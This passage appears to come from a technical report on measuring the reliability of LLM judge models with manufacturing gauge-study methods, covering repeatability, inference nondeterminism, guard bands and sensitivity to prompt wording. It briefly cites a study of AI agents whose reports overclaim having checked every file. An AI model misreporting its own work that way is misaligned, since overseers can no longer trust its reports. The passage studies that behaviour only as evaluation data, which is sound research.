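GaryAC, a commenter on Wheeler's 2011 article, offered a reasonable defense of the limits, objecting that Wheeler had no way to judge a gauge when there is a specification to meet, and that people used these arguments to avoid the hard work of getting an adequate measurement. According to Minitab, the two approaches differ because AIAG's limits come from an industry that needs precise measurements to meet tight tolerances, while Wheeler's classes come from using gauges to detect shifts in a process average.

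AIAG does show how measurement error affects the first kind of use. Manufacturers often summarise a process by its capability index, the tolerance divided by six standard deviations of the parts. A process with a true index of 2.0 appears to have 1.96 if the error takes up 10% of the tolerance, 1.71 at 30% and 1.28 at 60%, so at 60% an excellent process would miss a target of 1.33. These figures show why a manufacturer with tight tolerances wants a smaller error than a control chart needs, though they don't establish 10% or 30% as the right cut-off.

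AIAG's manual states in capital letters that the percentages will not sum to 100. Some people assume they do, but that misreading doesn't make the limits themselves too strict.

### Whether the limits suit a five-point scale

LLM graders are used in both ways. A lab that tracks a chatbot's average harmfulness from week to week is looking for shifts, so Wheeler's reasoning applies fairly directly. A lab that uses the grader to block individual responses is closer to an inspector who accepts or rejects parts. But AIAG's limits also rest on assumptions that hold for shafts and often fail for graded text.

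These calculations apply to readings on a continuous scale. AIAG treats visual standards with five to seven classes, such as "very good" to "very poor", in a separate section and rules out the preceding analyses for them. A harmfulness rubric from 1 to 5 closely resembles such a standard. It also fails AIAG's rule of thumb that an instrument should divide the process variation or the tolerance into at least ten parts. A lab can still calculate variance components for such a scale, but it cannot cite AIAG to justify applying the 10 and 30 limits to the result.

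The limits are also strict for a scale this coarse. In the worked example, the total variance is 2.00, so a percent GRR of 10 would allow an error variance of only 0.02. If the grader's only error were to grade one point too high, it could do so on about one call in fifty. A percent GRR of 30 would allow that error on nearly one call in four. Choosing more varied cases can raise the total variance, but grades between 1 and 5 can't have a variance above 4. Even at that maximum, with half the grades at each end of the scale, a percent GRR of 10 would require an error standard deviation of 0.2 points or less.

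For a gauge with a percent GRR above 30, AIAG suggests averaging several readings of the same part. This costs little with a language model, but averaging repeated calls to one judge model reduces only the repeat noise. In the example, unlimited repeats would still leave the 0.15 of variance due to the judge models, and percent GRR would fall only to 29.

### How the choice of cases changes the result

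Percent GRR compares the error with the variation between the cases in the study, so a lab can improve the figure by changing the cases. Suppose it replaces its borderline responses with plainly harmless and plainly dangerous ones, and the case variance rises from 1.65 to 3.00. With the same error, percent GRR drops from 42 to 32. Judge models probably also disagree less about obvious cases. If that reduced the error variance from 0.35 to 0.20, percent GRR would be 25 and the grader could distinguish five categories, so the same grader would now pass in a factory.

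The opposite happens when the responses are similar. If the lab tests a well-behaved chatbot with a case variance of only 0.30, the same error variance of 0.35 gives a percent GRR of 73 and a single category. Making a chatbot safer can have this effect because it removes the harmful answers that spread out the grades. SPC for Excel describes the same problem in factories, where a gauge's share of the variance grows as engineers make the process more consistent. Similarly, the repeat noise in *MÖVE* matters little across the full ranking of models but a great deal when comparing models ranked next to each other.

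Quality Magazine advises, "You need bad parts to do a good GR&R", which is sound if the production process makes bad parts. But AIAG warns of suppliers who lower their GR&R percentage by making parts outside the range the process produces. If the sample does not represent production, AIAG tells the analyst to ignore the study's total variation and compare the measurement error with a separate estimate of the process variation, or with the tolerance.

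A lab could do the same by estimating the grader's error from a small study with repeats, and the total variance from single grades on a few thousand responses like those it plans to evaluate. If those grades have a variance of 1.00 and the error variance is 0.35, percent GRR is 59, however varied the cases in the small study were. But the lab can reuse the error estimate only if the measurement is the same. Jiang and Yang require the scale, the period, the statistical model and the included sources of error to match. For example, an error estimated for the average of three calls doesn't apply to single calls, and an estimate from before a model update may not apply afterwards.

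The error may also depend on the cases, as it did in Messing's safety data. When a gauge's error changes with the parts, AIAG says the largest error should be small compared with the process variation or the specification, whichever is narrower. For a safety grader, this means reporting the error on the most contentious type of request separately, because an average over all types would hide it.

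### Rubrics without tolerances

A shaft's tolerance comes from its function, since a shaft that is too wide will jam and one that is too narrow will rattle. Most rubrics have no comparable basis for a tolerance. The ends of a scale are not specification limits, and no product fails because its harmfulness score is too low. If a lab nevertheless treated the whole scale from 1 to 5 as the tolerance, the precision-to-tolerance ratio would be 6 × 0.59 / 4 = 0.89. Even in factories, tolerances are partly negotiated. A reader of the trade magazine Quality Digest complained that one can improve a gauge's rating by adjusting the specification or renegotiating it with the customer. A lab could change a rubric's tolerance without a customer's agreement.

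Researchers who evaluate LLM graders have mostly used reliability or correlation coefficients instead, often with limits no better founded than AIAG's. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires a correlation of at least 0.80 between a judge model's scores and the human consensus, citing a convention that calls this "very strong". This is a different quantity from the 0.80 in the conversion table. A grader that scored every response exactly one point above the human consensus would still correlate perfectly with it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, accept a rubric for emotional support partly because its reliability across a panel of five judge models is 0.91. However, AIAG's limits apply to single readings, and they report correlations of only 0.47 to 0.63 for individual judge models.

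*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) takes the more defensible approach of setting thresholds before data collection and basing them on the standards of the field in question. In its comparison with human experts, the grader must agree with them roughly as well as they agree with each other. One of its thresholds applies to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, not to the estimate. Under such a rule, the lab's intraclass correlation of 0.825 would fail a limit of 0.80 because its interval starts at 0.32.

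Setting a limit in advance prevents a lab from choosing one that its grader happens to meet, but the limit may turn out to be impossible to meet. This happened to Zhu and Zhang, whose instrument failed both of its limits. More data would not have helped, since a simulated design with 748,000 calls failed in all 500 runs. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that neither limit could be met. They now recommend measuring the noise first, then simulating how often a limit would pass good and bad instruments before fixing it.

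### A guard band around the pass mark

When a lab uses the grader to make decisions about individual responses, it can skip the percentages and work directly from the measurement error. William Levinson, commenting on Wheeler's 2021 article, considers the gauge's standard deviation more useful than any of the ratios, because a factory can use it to calculate the chance of passing bad parts and scrapping good ones. AIAG distinguishes parts so bad that the gauge always rejects them, parts so good that it always accepts them, and parts near the specification limit, where measurement error can change the decision. A guard band makes the pass mark stricter than the limit, so that most readings from bad parts fail.

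Suppose the lab wants to pass only those responses whose harmfulness, averaged over many judge models and calls, would be below 2.5. A single grade has an error with a standard deviation of 0.59. If the errors are normally distributed and the lab accepts a 5% chance of passing a response that is exactly at the limit, the guard band is

$$1.645 \times 0.59 = 0.97$$

and the pass mark is 2.5 − 0.97 = 1.53. Only responses with a grade of 1 pass. By the same reasoning on the other side of the limit, the lab can confidently fail responses with a grade above 3.47, so it rejects those with a 4 or 5. A person has to review the 2s and 3s.

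This protection also causes the lab to reject acceptable responses. A response with a true average of 2.0 is acceptable, but it would miss the pass mark about 79% of the time. The lab can narrow the guard band by averaging scores. With three judge models and three calls to each, the error variance falls to 0.05/3 + 0.10/3 + 0.20/9 = 0.072, the guard band narrows to 0.44, and the pass mark rises to 2.06. The same response would then miss the pass mark about 41% of the time.

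The guard band's width is uncertain because it depends on an estimate from three judge models. The upper limit for the variance in their strictness was 2.61. If that were the true value, the guard band for a single grade would be 2.8 points wide, and even a grade of 1 could not pass. The calculation also assumes that the judge models have no bias. If they all rate a certain kind of dangerous answer half a point too low, the lab has to lower the pass mark by another half point for that kind of answer.

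Whole-number grades are not normally distributed either, so the real risk may differ from 5%. The lab can check by repeatedly grading responses close to the limit. Michael Petrovich, replying to Wheeler in 2011, similarly recommended that factories choose parts deliberately across the instrument's range, including some near the specification limits, because a random sample could mislead. Choosing a sample this way would distort percent GRR but not the guard band, which doesn't depend on how much the cases vary.

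Other signs besides distance from the pass mark can show that a verdict needs review. Ba and colleagues give each panel verdict a risk score based on how uncertain the panel is, how far individual judge models depart from what the others predict, and how much the verdict depends on details such as answer order. Calculating the score requires no reference labels. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the panel's majority was wrong 34% of the time overall and 19.5% of the time in the half of cases with the lowest risk scores. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the same selection reduced the error rate from 23% to 6%. The score only ranks verdicts by risk, so a lab still needs some reference labels to find out how many errors remain among the verdicts it accepts.

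## Repeatability: the same grader on the same case

In the worked example, repeat noise was the largest part of the measurement error, with a variance of 0.20 out of 0.35. A lab can measure it by sending the same request again, but depending on what changes between the calls, the lab can mistake other noise for repeat noise or miss repeat noise that is there.

### What counts as a repeat

A repeat must be a new call with exactly the same request, including the order of the two answers if the grader compares a pair. The temperature, length limit, any reasoning-length setting and the code that extracts the verdict must also stay the same. The judge model must write a new reply without seeing the old one.

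Small departures from an exact repeat can matter a lot. In an early test by Zhu and Zhang, the judge model answered A or B, and the researchers swapped the meanings of the two letters between readings. The two sets of rankings had a median correlation of −0.63, so they tended to be in opposite orders. This was mostly because the model preferred one letter, which an exact repeat would not have revealed.

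### Why identical requests get different answers

A judge model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Suppose the only likely tokens for the judge model's grade are "4", with a score of 2.0, and "3", with a score of 1.5. At a temperature $T$ of 1, the software writes "4" on 62% of calls. At 0.25 it writes "4" on 88%, and at zero it always picks the token with the highest score. Any temperature above zero therefore produces different grades across repeated calls by design.

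A lab can reproduce the random draws by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates them. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed has no effect on small numerical differences in the scores. Zhu and Zhang also found one provider that rejects a temperature of zero and another that rejects a seed.

The numerical differences come from rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

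Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how this variation reaches the customer. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. Each processor core can handle whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and combine the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the customer can neither see nor control.

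Thinking Machines Lab shows that the unpredictable order in which processor cores finish is rarely why a model's answers vary, though many engineers had blamed it. The lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. A server would also repeat its answers exactly if it received the same full set of requests again, but each customer controls only their own. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) separates variation between identical runs, which is uncommon in current models, from variation caused by other requests in the batch. Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that other customers' requests can affect which ones.

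These differences are usually in the last digit and harmless. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can alter which one comes first. The rest of the reply builds on the changed token, so a judge model that reasons at length before its verdict has more chances to diverge. In the test reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were the same with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

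Such "batch-invariant" software is available, including a version for a widely used open-source server described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). But it is slower. *LLM-42* (2026) found one batch-invariant implementation of a basic operation up to seven times slower than the ordinary one, and suggests that the slowdown may be why providers use deterministic computation mainly for debugging and verification.

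Grades can also change because the provider has changed something behind a fixed model name. In 2025, Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* described aliases, short names that automatically point to the newest version of a model. A lab that uses an alias may therefore switch judge models without noticing. Specifying the exact version prevents this switch, but other changes are still possible. Anthropic says that a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed for a given identifier, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

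A change of this kind is drift, not repeat noise. Averaging reduces repeat noise because that noise moves each grade up or down independently, but a change at the provider can shift every later grade in the same direction. A lab that runs all its repeats in one afternoon will probably miss the shift.

### How much grades vary between repeats

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models on three sets of cases, repeating each run three times with the same prompts and settings. On SummaC, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source. On SummEval, they rated summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. On MT-Bench, they chose between two chatbots' conversations or declared a tie.

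They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance matters when one verdict is much more common than the others. If a grader passes 95% of responses at random, two runs will agree on 90.5% of cases even though the verdicts don't depend on the responses. Researchers commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8.

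| Judge model | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | SummaC accuracy, single run | With sampling off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, judged against human labels. Even Qwen, the most consistent of the three, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. Extra runs, up to ten in early trials, barely changed alpha. This is expected because more repeats measure the noise of a single call more precisely without reducing it.

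On SummEval, repeated ratings from Qwen and from DeepSeek agreed well on coherence and consistency but poorly on fluency. Similar cases lower alpha, just as they worsen percent GRR. If nearly all the summaries were fluent, that similarity, rather than the judge models, would explain part of the low alpha for fluency.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer cases and many more repeats. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 questions 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for their question. The variation was concentrated in a minority of questions. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but each model had eight questions above 20%. The highest figure was 56%, which could exceed half because the models could also declare a tie.

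These averages understate how often two calls disagree. If a share $p$ of verdicts goes against the majority, two new calls disagree with a probability of at least $2p(1-p)$. Applying this formula to GPT-4o-mini's results question by question gives about 18%, while an average of 13.3% of its verdicts go against the majority.

Two features of the design make the noise look larger than it would in many evaluations. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the answers also changed at random between trials, so the trials were not pure repeats. A judge model that always chose the first answer would disagree with its own majority verdict almost half the time, even though it would be perfectly repeatable with the order fixed.

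Yagubyan then simulated how many trials a majority vote needs to reproduce the 50-trial verdict. A single trial reproduced it 86.6% of the time. On average, three trials were enough to reproduce it 90% of the time, and eleven were enough for 95%. The 14 easier questions needed one trial for 90% and three for 95%. The 15 harder questions needed 15 trials for 90%, and 50 trials were not enough for 95%.

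If every question had a 13.6% chance of a minority verdict, the result of three votes would match the majority verdict about 95% of the time. The study needed eleven votes because its average combines questions with almost no noise and very noisy ones. When 40% of verdicts go against the majority, the result of eleven votes matches it only about 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 votes. On questions that close, even the 50-trial verdict depends partly on chance. A majority vote also gives only the judge model's most common verdict, which may be wrong.

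The same judge models also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. Repeat noise had a standard deviation of 0.60 points and made up 44.7% of the variance of those scores, equivalent to a percent GRR of 67. The percentage is high partly because nearly all the answers were good, but the standard deviation is still larger than the gaps between most competing answers.

A more recent judge model with a more concrete question gave much more consistent verdicts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied AI agents that had not read every file they needed to check. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each agent's report admitted this, left it out or claimed full coverage. The researchers collected eight verdicts on identical input for each of 774 reports. All eight agreed for 91.1% of reports, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Disagreement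 was again concentrated in a small share of the reports, with the 69 that lacked a unanimous verdict averaging about two dissenting verdicts out of eight. We can't tell from this study how much of the improvement came from the stronger model and how much from the clearer question.

### Zhu and Zhang's audit

Zhu and Zhang investigated at length why their instrument had failed both of its limits. Their two campaigns made 52,988 request attempts and received 52,574 responses, but the two failing figures come from only 31 groups of solutions and 100 pairs of identical requests.

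In the first campaign, one model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. A second model, run at temperature zero, read part of a solution and gave the probability that its final answer would be right. When grading was repeated, the median change in these probabilities was 0.0067, within the limit of 0.03. However, the order of the four solutions changed too much, with a median rank correlation of 0.400, below the required 0.90.

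This happened because the solutions were nearly tied. In a typical group, the two closest probabilities differed by about 0.0000000003, and the noise was about twenty million times larger than that. The generating model was right 78% of the time, and only 16% of problems had both right and wrong solutions, so there was little to rank in the rest. We can therefore infer very little from the 0.400 figure about graders whose cases really differ.

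In the second campaign, the judge model ranked ten candidates in each of 100 requests. The researchers sent the same requests again at least a day later, and 78 rankings were identical, short of the required 99. An exact match is a strict test because a ranking of ten contains 45 pairs, and one swap between neighbours is enough to fail. The top choice matched in 95 of the 100 rankings, and 98.6% of the pairs kept their order.

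The researchers first called this "overnight drift", which suggests that something had changed at the provider. To check, they sent the same requests in five sessions a day, at least two hours apart, for two days. The median agreement was 80.5% between sessions on the same day and 80.0% between sessions on different days. In a second round over five days, the corresponding figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. The noise appeared within an afternoon, and waiting another day made no measurable difference. Same-day agreement ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%, but the researchers could not predict the worst day from anything they could record. Seven days of sampling is too little to establish that a model will behave the same way for months.

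Changing provider did not remove the noise. Across 4,000 calls to four providers, median same-day agreement was 88% for DeepSeek's model, 85% for OpenAI's, 78% for Qwen and 74% for Mistral's. These figures measure stability, not the quality of the judgments. Some providers return a fingerprint, a code that identifies the server's configuration, but it was little help. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values in one day, and rankings with matching fingerprints agreed slightly less often than rankings with different ones. DeepSeek returned the same fingerprint every time, but 12% of its rankings still changed.

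The last test used an open model on the researchers' own server with batch-invariant software. When the server was otherwise idle, 1.28% of rankings disagreed, so the software did not guarantee identical answers even then. With eight other streams of requests running, 10.75% disagreed. Both disagreement rates leave out malformed replies and would be higher with them included. A heavy load can evidently cause as much instability as the researchers saw at commercial providers, though they can't tell from outside whether it is the cause there. They tested only one model on one set-up.

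The closeness of the candidates largely explains the 0.400 and also lowers the agreement figures between 74% and 88%. Most of the changes were swaps between neighbours in the ranking, so a grader should agree with itself more often on better-separated cases. When the researchers built candidates with known arithmetic errors, the order of the correct solution and a wrong one changed over four passes in only 19 of 765 pairs. That result isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because the passes were minutes apart and the researchers used a different measure. The closeness of the candidates has less effect on the comparison between same-day and different-day agreement, since both sides used the same requests. It also has less effect on the basic finding that identical requests can produce different outputs while everything the provider reports stays constant.

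### One grade and the average of many

Repeat noise that would ruin a decision about one response may hardly affect an evaluation's average score. If the errors are independent, the repeat noise in an average over $n$ cases, with $r$ calls for each, has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_E}{nr}}$$

With a repeat variance of 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.45 points for a single grade and 0.03 points for the average over 200 cases graded once each.

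In the repeated runs from *MÖVE*, GPT-4o mini's grades varied even at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for a single case had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric. For the average over 200 cases, dividing by the square root of 200 gives a standard deviation of about 0.003 to 0.004. The corresponding 95% interval is about 0.012 to 0.015 wide, close to the reported widths of 0.009 to 0.021.

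In *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation*, Jade and Yartsev (2025) had ChatGPT grade 557 answers from a postgraduate medical course in five separate sessions at temperature zero. Differences between the sessions' averages accounted for 0.01% of the variance, so no session was noticeably stricter than another. The residual, which covers the changes in individual grades from session to session, accounted for 28.91%. Its standard deviation was about 1.3 marks out of 10, enough to matter to a student. ChatGPT's average grade was stable across sessions but 1.34 marks below the human expert's.

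Similarly, the main percentages in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* moved by less than one percentage point when the researchers picked a different verdict from the eight for each report. This stability depends on the errors cancelling out. But when real failures are rare, mistaken verdicts on acceptable responses can raise the failure rate. Adding cases also doesn't reduce the effect of a judge model's general strictness, or of a provider change that shifts all the grades together.

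A lab can watch for such a change by grading the same set of, say, 200 cases each week and comparing the averages. The real differences between cases cancel, so if nothing has changed, two weekly averages differ only through repeat noise, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.045. By the three-standard-error rule that Wheeler applies to control charts, a change of more than 0.13 points would be a warning. The lab should also compare the grades case by case, because an update could make the grader harsher on some cases and more lenient on others without moving the average. With only repeat noise, the week-to-week differences for individual cases should have a variance of about 0.40.

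### False repeatability

A study can also miss substantial repeat noise if the service that relays its calls returns stored replies instead of new ones, because the judge models will then appear perfectly consistent. This happened at first in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, where the service returned stored replies for 99.8% of the repeat cells.

The effect of copied grades on the results depends on the study design. If the lab in the worked example had used one judge model and received three copies of each grade, the 0.20 of repeat variance would have counted as real differences between cases, and its percent GRR would have been 0 instead of the expected 32. With three judge models, the copies would add no information beyond a single call per cell, so the 0.20 would merge with the interaction between case and judge model without the lab knowing. The lab would conclude that averaging repeated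 calls was useless, even though averaging would reduce more than half of the error variance.

A new reply should have a new response identifier, so it is worth logging the identifier and time of every call to detect cached replies. Identical written reasoning at a high temperature is another sign that a reply may have come from a cache. Switching the cache off is better than adding a random number to each prompt, because the random number would make the requests no longer identical. Prompt caching is harmless here because it reuses only the processing of the input, and the judge model still writes a new reply.

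Temperature zero can hide noise in a similar way. Suppose a judge model gives "unsafe" a probability of 52% and "safe" 48%. At a temperature of 1, repeated calls split almost evenly, so the lab can see that the case is close. At temperature zero, nearly every call returns "unsafe", and the case looks the same as one where "unsafe" has a probability of 99%. The underlying probabilities are still nearly even, and a trivial edit to the response could reverse the verdict on every call.

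Fixing the seed has the same drawback, which *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* calls "fixed randomness". In the paper's experiment, three judge models picked the best of five answers 100 times, with only the seed changing. Agreement between the models ranged from 0.167 to 1.000, although half the values lay between 0.395 and 0.469. A lab that used one fixed seed would get the same figure on every run and could not tell whether that figure was typical.

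In Yagubyan's study, setting the temperature to zero cut the share of verdicts that differed from the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to numerical differences at the provider. If Yagubyan shuffled the answers in this test too, their changing order may have caused some of it instead. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, more consistent grades were not more accurate. With sampling off, all three judge models agreed with the human labels slightly less often than in an average single run with sampling on, and less often than the majority verdict of three such runs.

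Temperature zero is still a reasonable setting for a grader because it makes results easier to reproduce. The lab should measure repeatability at the temperature it will use, so that it measures the noise its results will contain. It can then look for close calls that temperature zero hides, either by grading a sample of cases several times at a higher temperature or by looking at the probabilities behind each verdict, as Ba and colleagues do.

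## Changing the wording of the grading prompt

A grader's grades can be the same on every repeat and still depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. To measure this, a lab writes several versions of the grading prompt and has the same judge model grade the same cases with each one. The spread between versions counts as measurement error only if all the versions mean the same thing.

### When two prompts are one instrument

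Messing treats prompts as versions of one instrument only if they have the same rubric, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode (such as rating one text or choosing between two). If any of these differs, the gap between the grades is the effect of a design choice. Messing would report such effects separately instead of averaging over them as noise.

A paraphrase should meet all four conditions, but a small change in wording can easily violate one. For example, replacing "How harmful is this response?" with "How much harm could this response do?" encourages the judge model to consider a worst case.

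A stricter definition of harm is clearly more than a change of wording, because it changes the rubric even if the rest of the prompt stays the same. If a lab included both definitions in its study, it would count score differences caused by its own indecision about what harm means as grader error.

A reordered rubric is harder to classify. By Messing's conditions it is the same instrument, because the criteria are the same, unless their order matters, as it does when the prompt says "Apply the first description that fits." *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* is much stricter and counts only typos, extra line breaks and swapped synonyms as versions of one prompt. It treats a full paraphrase or a reordered rubric as a new instrument that needs its own test. Messing's conditions seem more useful to a lab that wants to know how much its results depend on who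 wrote the prompt, because two people's wordings of the same instruction would differ by much more than a typo.

Asking the judge model to reason before it gives a grade creates a different instrument and can affect repeatability as well as the grades. When Feng and colleagues let Google's Gemma 4 think before choosing between two responses, the chance that two identical requests would get different verdicts rose from 1.3% to 9.3%, although the estimated error against the correct answers fell. A repeatability figure measured without reasoning therefore doesn't apply to the same prompt with reasoning.

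Someone has to check that the wordings are equivalent. Messing had a language model write them, and Feng and colleagues leave human review of theirs to future work. One reasonable check is to show a reviewer both wordings alongside some borderline cases and ask whether the correct grade for any case depends on which wording is used. The reviewer shouldn't see the grader's results first, because someone who has seen them may be tempted to reject a wording that gave odd grades, which would hide the instability the study was meant to find.

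### The prompt that left out the answer format

One unsuitable wording can greatly increase the share of variance attributed to the prompt. In Messing's test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, one of the five prompt variants omitted the instruction about how to format the answer. Messing excluded that variant; including it would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Accuracy under the other four variants ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

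A simple calculation shows how one prompt out of five can have this effect. Suppose four wordings produce exactly the same answers, 85% of them correct, while under the fifth the scoring code can't read any answer and marks them all wrong. With many questions, the variance components are:

| Source | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.077 | 31% |
| Wording | 0.145 | 59% |
| Question-by-wording interaction | 0.026 | 10% |

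Wording accounts for 69% of the total variance, although the system's knowledge is the same under the fifth prompt as under the others. Without the fifth prompt, wording accounts for none of the variance. Messing's data had other sources of variance too, so 69% is close to 70% partly by luck.

The exclusion is defensible because the variant breaks the condition about answer format, which anyone could have seen from its text before making any calls. But with the variant excluded, the 2.7% measures only how much the results vary among competently written prompts. A lab that might use a prompt without a format instruction still faces the larger risk.

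The prompts in this test went to the systems being evaluated, and code compared their answers with the key. Because no judge model was involved, the 70% and 2.7% figures don't measure how sensitive a judge model is to its grading prompt. The same kind of failure can still occur in grading, since a grader also relies on code to extract a verdict from free text. Suppose a reworded prompt makes the judge model write "this would concern me" where the code looks for "unsafe". If the code treats anything unreadable as safe, the system's measured failure rate falls even though its behavior hasn't changed. Counting unreadable replies separately for each wording would catch this with little effort.

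### Shifts that averaging removes

The earlier model separates a shift common to all cases, $W$, from a case-by-wording interaction, $CW$. The lab in the worked example might find that one version of its prompt raises every score by 0.2 points, and that another lowers scores only on medical questions.

Averaging over cases treats the two very differently. In Messing's formula for the variance of an average grade, for one judge model at one temperature, these two effects of wording contribute

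$$\frac{\sigma^2_W}{w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{CW}}{nw}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $w$ the number of wordings that the lab averages over. More cases shrink only the second term. More wordings shrink both.

The worked example assumed a wording variance of 0.05 and an interaction variance of 0.15. For a single grade under one wording, the interaction matters more, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points against 0.22 for the wording. Averaging over 200 cases reduces the interaction's standard deviation to 0.03 points but leaves the wording's at 0.22. Adding more cases would not reduce the wording's standard deviation, but averaging over five wordings would reduce it to 0.10.

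The first term also includes the judge-by-wording interaction when the study uses only one judge model. If the lab uses only one wording, the shift is a constant offset in every result it reports, and a confidence interval can be narrow without accounting for any of it.

### Forty-eight wordings and two judge models

Feng and colleagues tested how the wording of a prompt affects judge models. They wrote 48 versions of a prompt for choosing the better of two responses, in four families of 12. One family varied the vocabulary, another the syntax and a third the organisation of the text. The fourth put the same five sentences in 12 different orders. Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 judged 40 pairs of responses with every prompt, in both response orders and at three temperatures, with four calls for each combination.

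Their measure has a convenient interpretation. Take two calls about the same pair of responses, with the answer order chosen at random each time. The prompt component is the extra chance that the verdicts disagree when each call also gets a randomly chosen wording, compared with two calls that share one. For Qwen, the results were:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two identical requests disagree | 35.4% | 0.6% |
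| Extra disagreement from wording, uncorrected | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Extra disagreement from wording, corrected | 1.1 points | 5.4 points |

Lowering the temperature made Qwen almost perfectly repeatable but nearly five times as sensitive to wording. The uncorrected estimate does not show this increase in sensitivity because it includes repeat noise. With $K$ prompts, two answer orders and $R$ calls per combination, repeat noise inflates the estimate by $(K-1)/(2KR)$ times the chance that identical requests disagree. This inflation accounts for 4.3 of the 5.5 points at temperature 1 and less than 0.1 points at temperature 0. A plain agreement figure is even more misleading. The share of verdicts that agreed across prompts rose from 57% to 71%, which looks like less dependence on wording, because agreement also rises when repeat noise falls.

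Lowering the temperature turns random variation between calls into a consistent difference between prompts, even though the judge model's underlying scores stay the same. Suppose that at temperature 1 the judge chooses answer A on 60% of calls with one wording and 40% with another. Most of the disagreement then comes from chance, and the wordings look similar. At temperature 0.2, the same scores give 88% and 12%. At temperature 0, the judge always chooses A with the first wording and never with the second.

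Sensitivity to wording also rose for Gemma, but by only 1.4 points. For both models, it rose within each of the four families and in further tests on 320 new items and 24 new prompts. The family of reordered sentences is especially informative because its prompts all contain the same five sentences, so a change in meaning is much less of a concern. Nobody checked that the other rewordings kept their meaning.

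These figures don't separate a common shift from an interaction, because Feng and colleagues measure the effect of wording within each item and then average. Most of the wording effect in this task is probably interaction. "Response 1" is a different text in every pair, so a wording can hardly favour it consistently, though it could produce more ties. The 5.4 points are therefore a reason for caution about individual verdicts, but they don't imply that an average over many pairs would change nearly as much. At temperature zero, Qwen's verdicts depended about three times as much on the order of the two answers as on the wording.

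A lab that sets its grader's temperature to zero should run its wording study at zero as well. A study at temperature 1 would understate how much the grader depends on its prompt.

### A limit of 0.1

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* proposes a pass mark for sensitivity to wording. Its model treats each version of the prompt as a question in an exam and each graded response as a student. The probability that version $p$ gives response $j$ a grade of at least $k$ is

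$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of response $j$, which is the same for all versions. Each version $p$ has its own sharpness $\alpha_p$ and its own thresholds $\beta_{pk}$, where $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality above which a grade of at least $k$ is more likely than not.

The researchers then take all the responses that got the same grade from one version of the prompt and calculate how much their estimated quality varies. They average this variation over the grades to get one number per version. The inconsistency score is the standard deviation of these numbers across the original prompt and its three variants, divided by their mean. It should be below 0.1. For example, the prompt would pass if the four numbers were 0.18, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.22.

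There are two reasons given for limiting the coefficient of variation to 0.1. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 75% of values then lie within 20% of the mean, and analytical chemistry and clinical epidemiology use the same limit. This is only a little better than the car industry's 10% limit, which has no explanation. The inequality is correct, but it doesn't show what goes wrong for a lab at 0.15.

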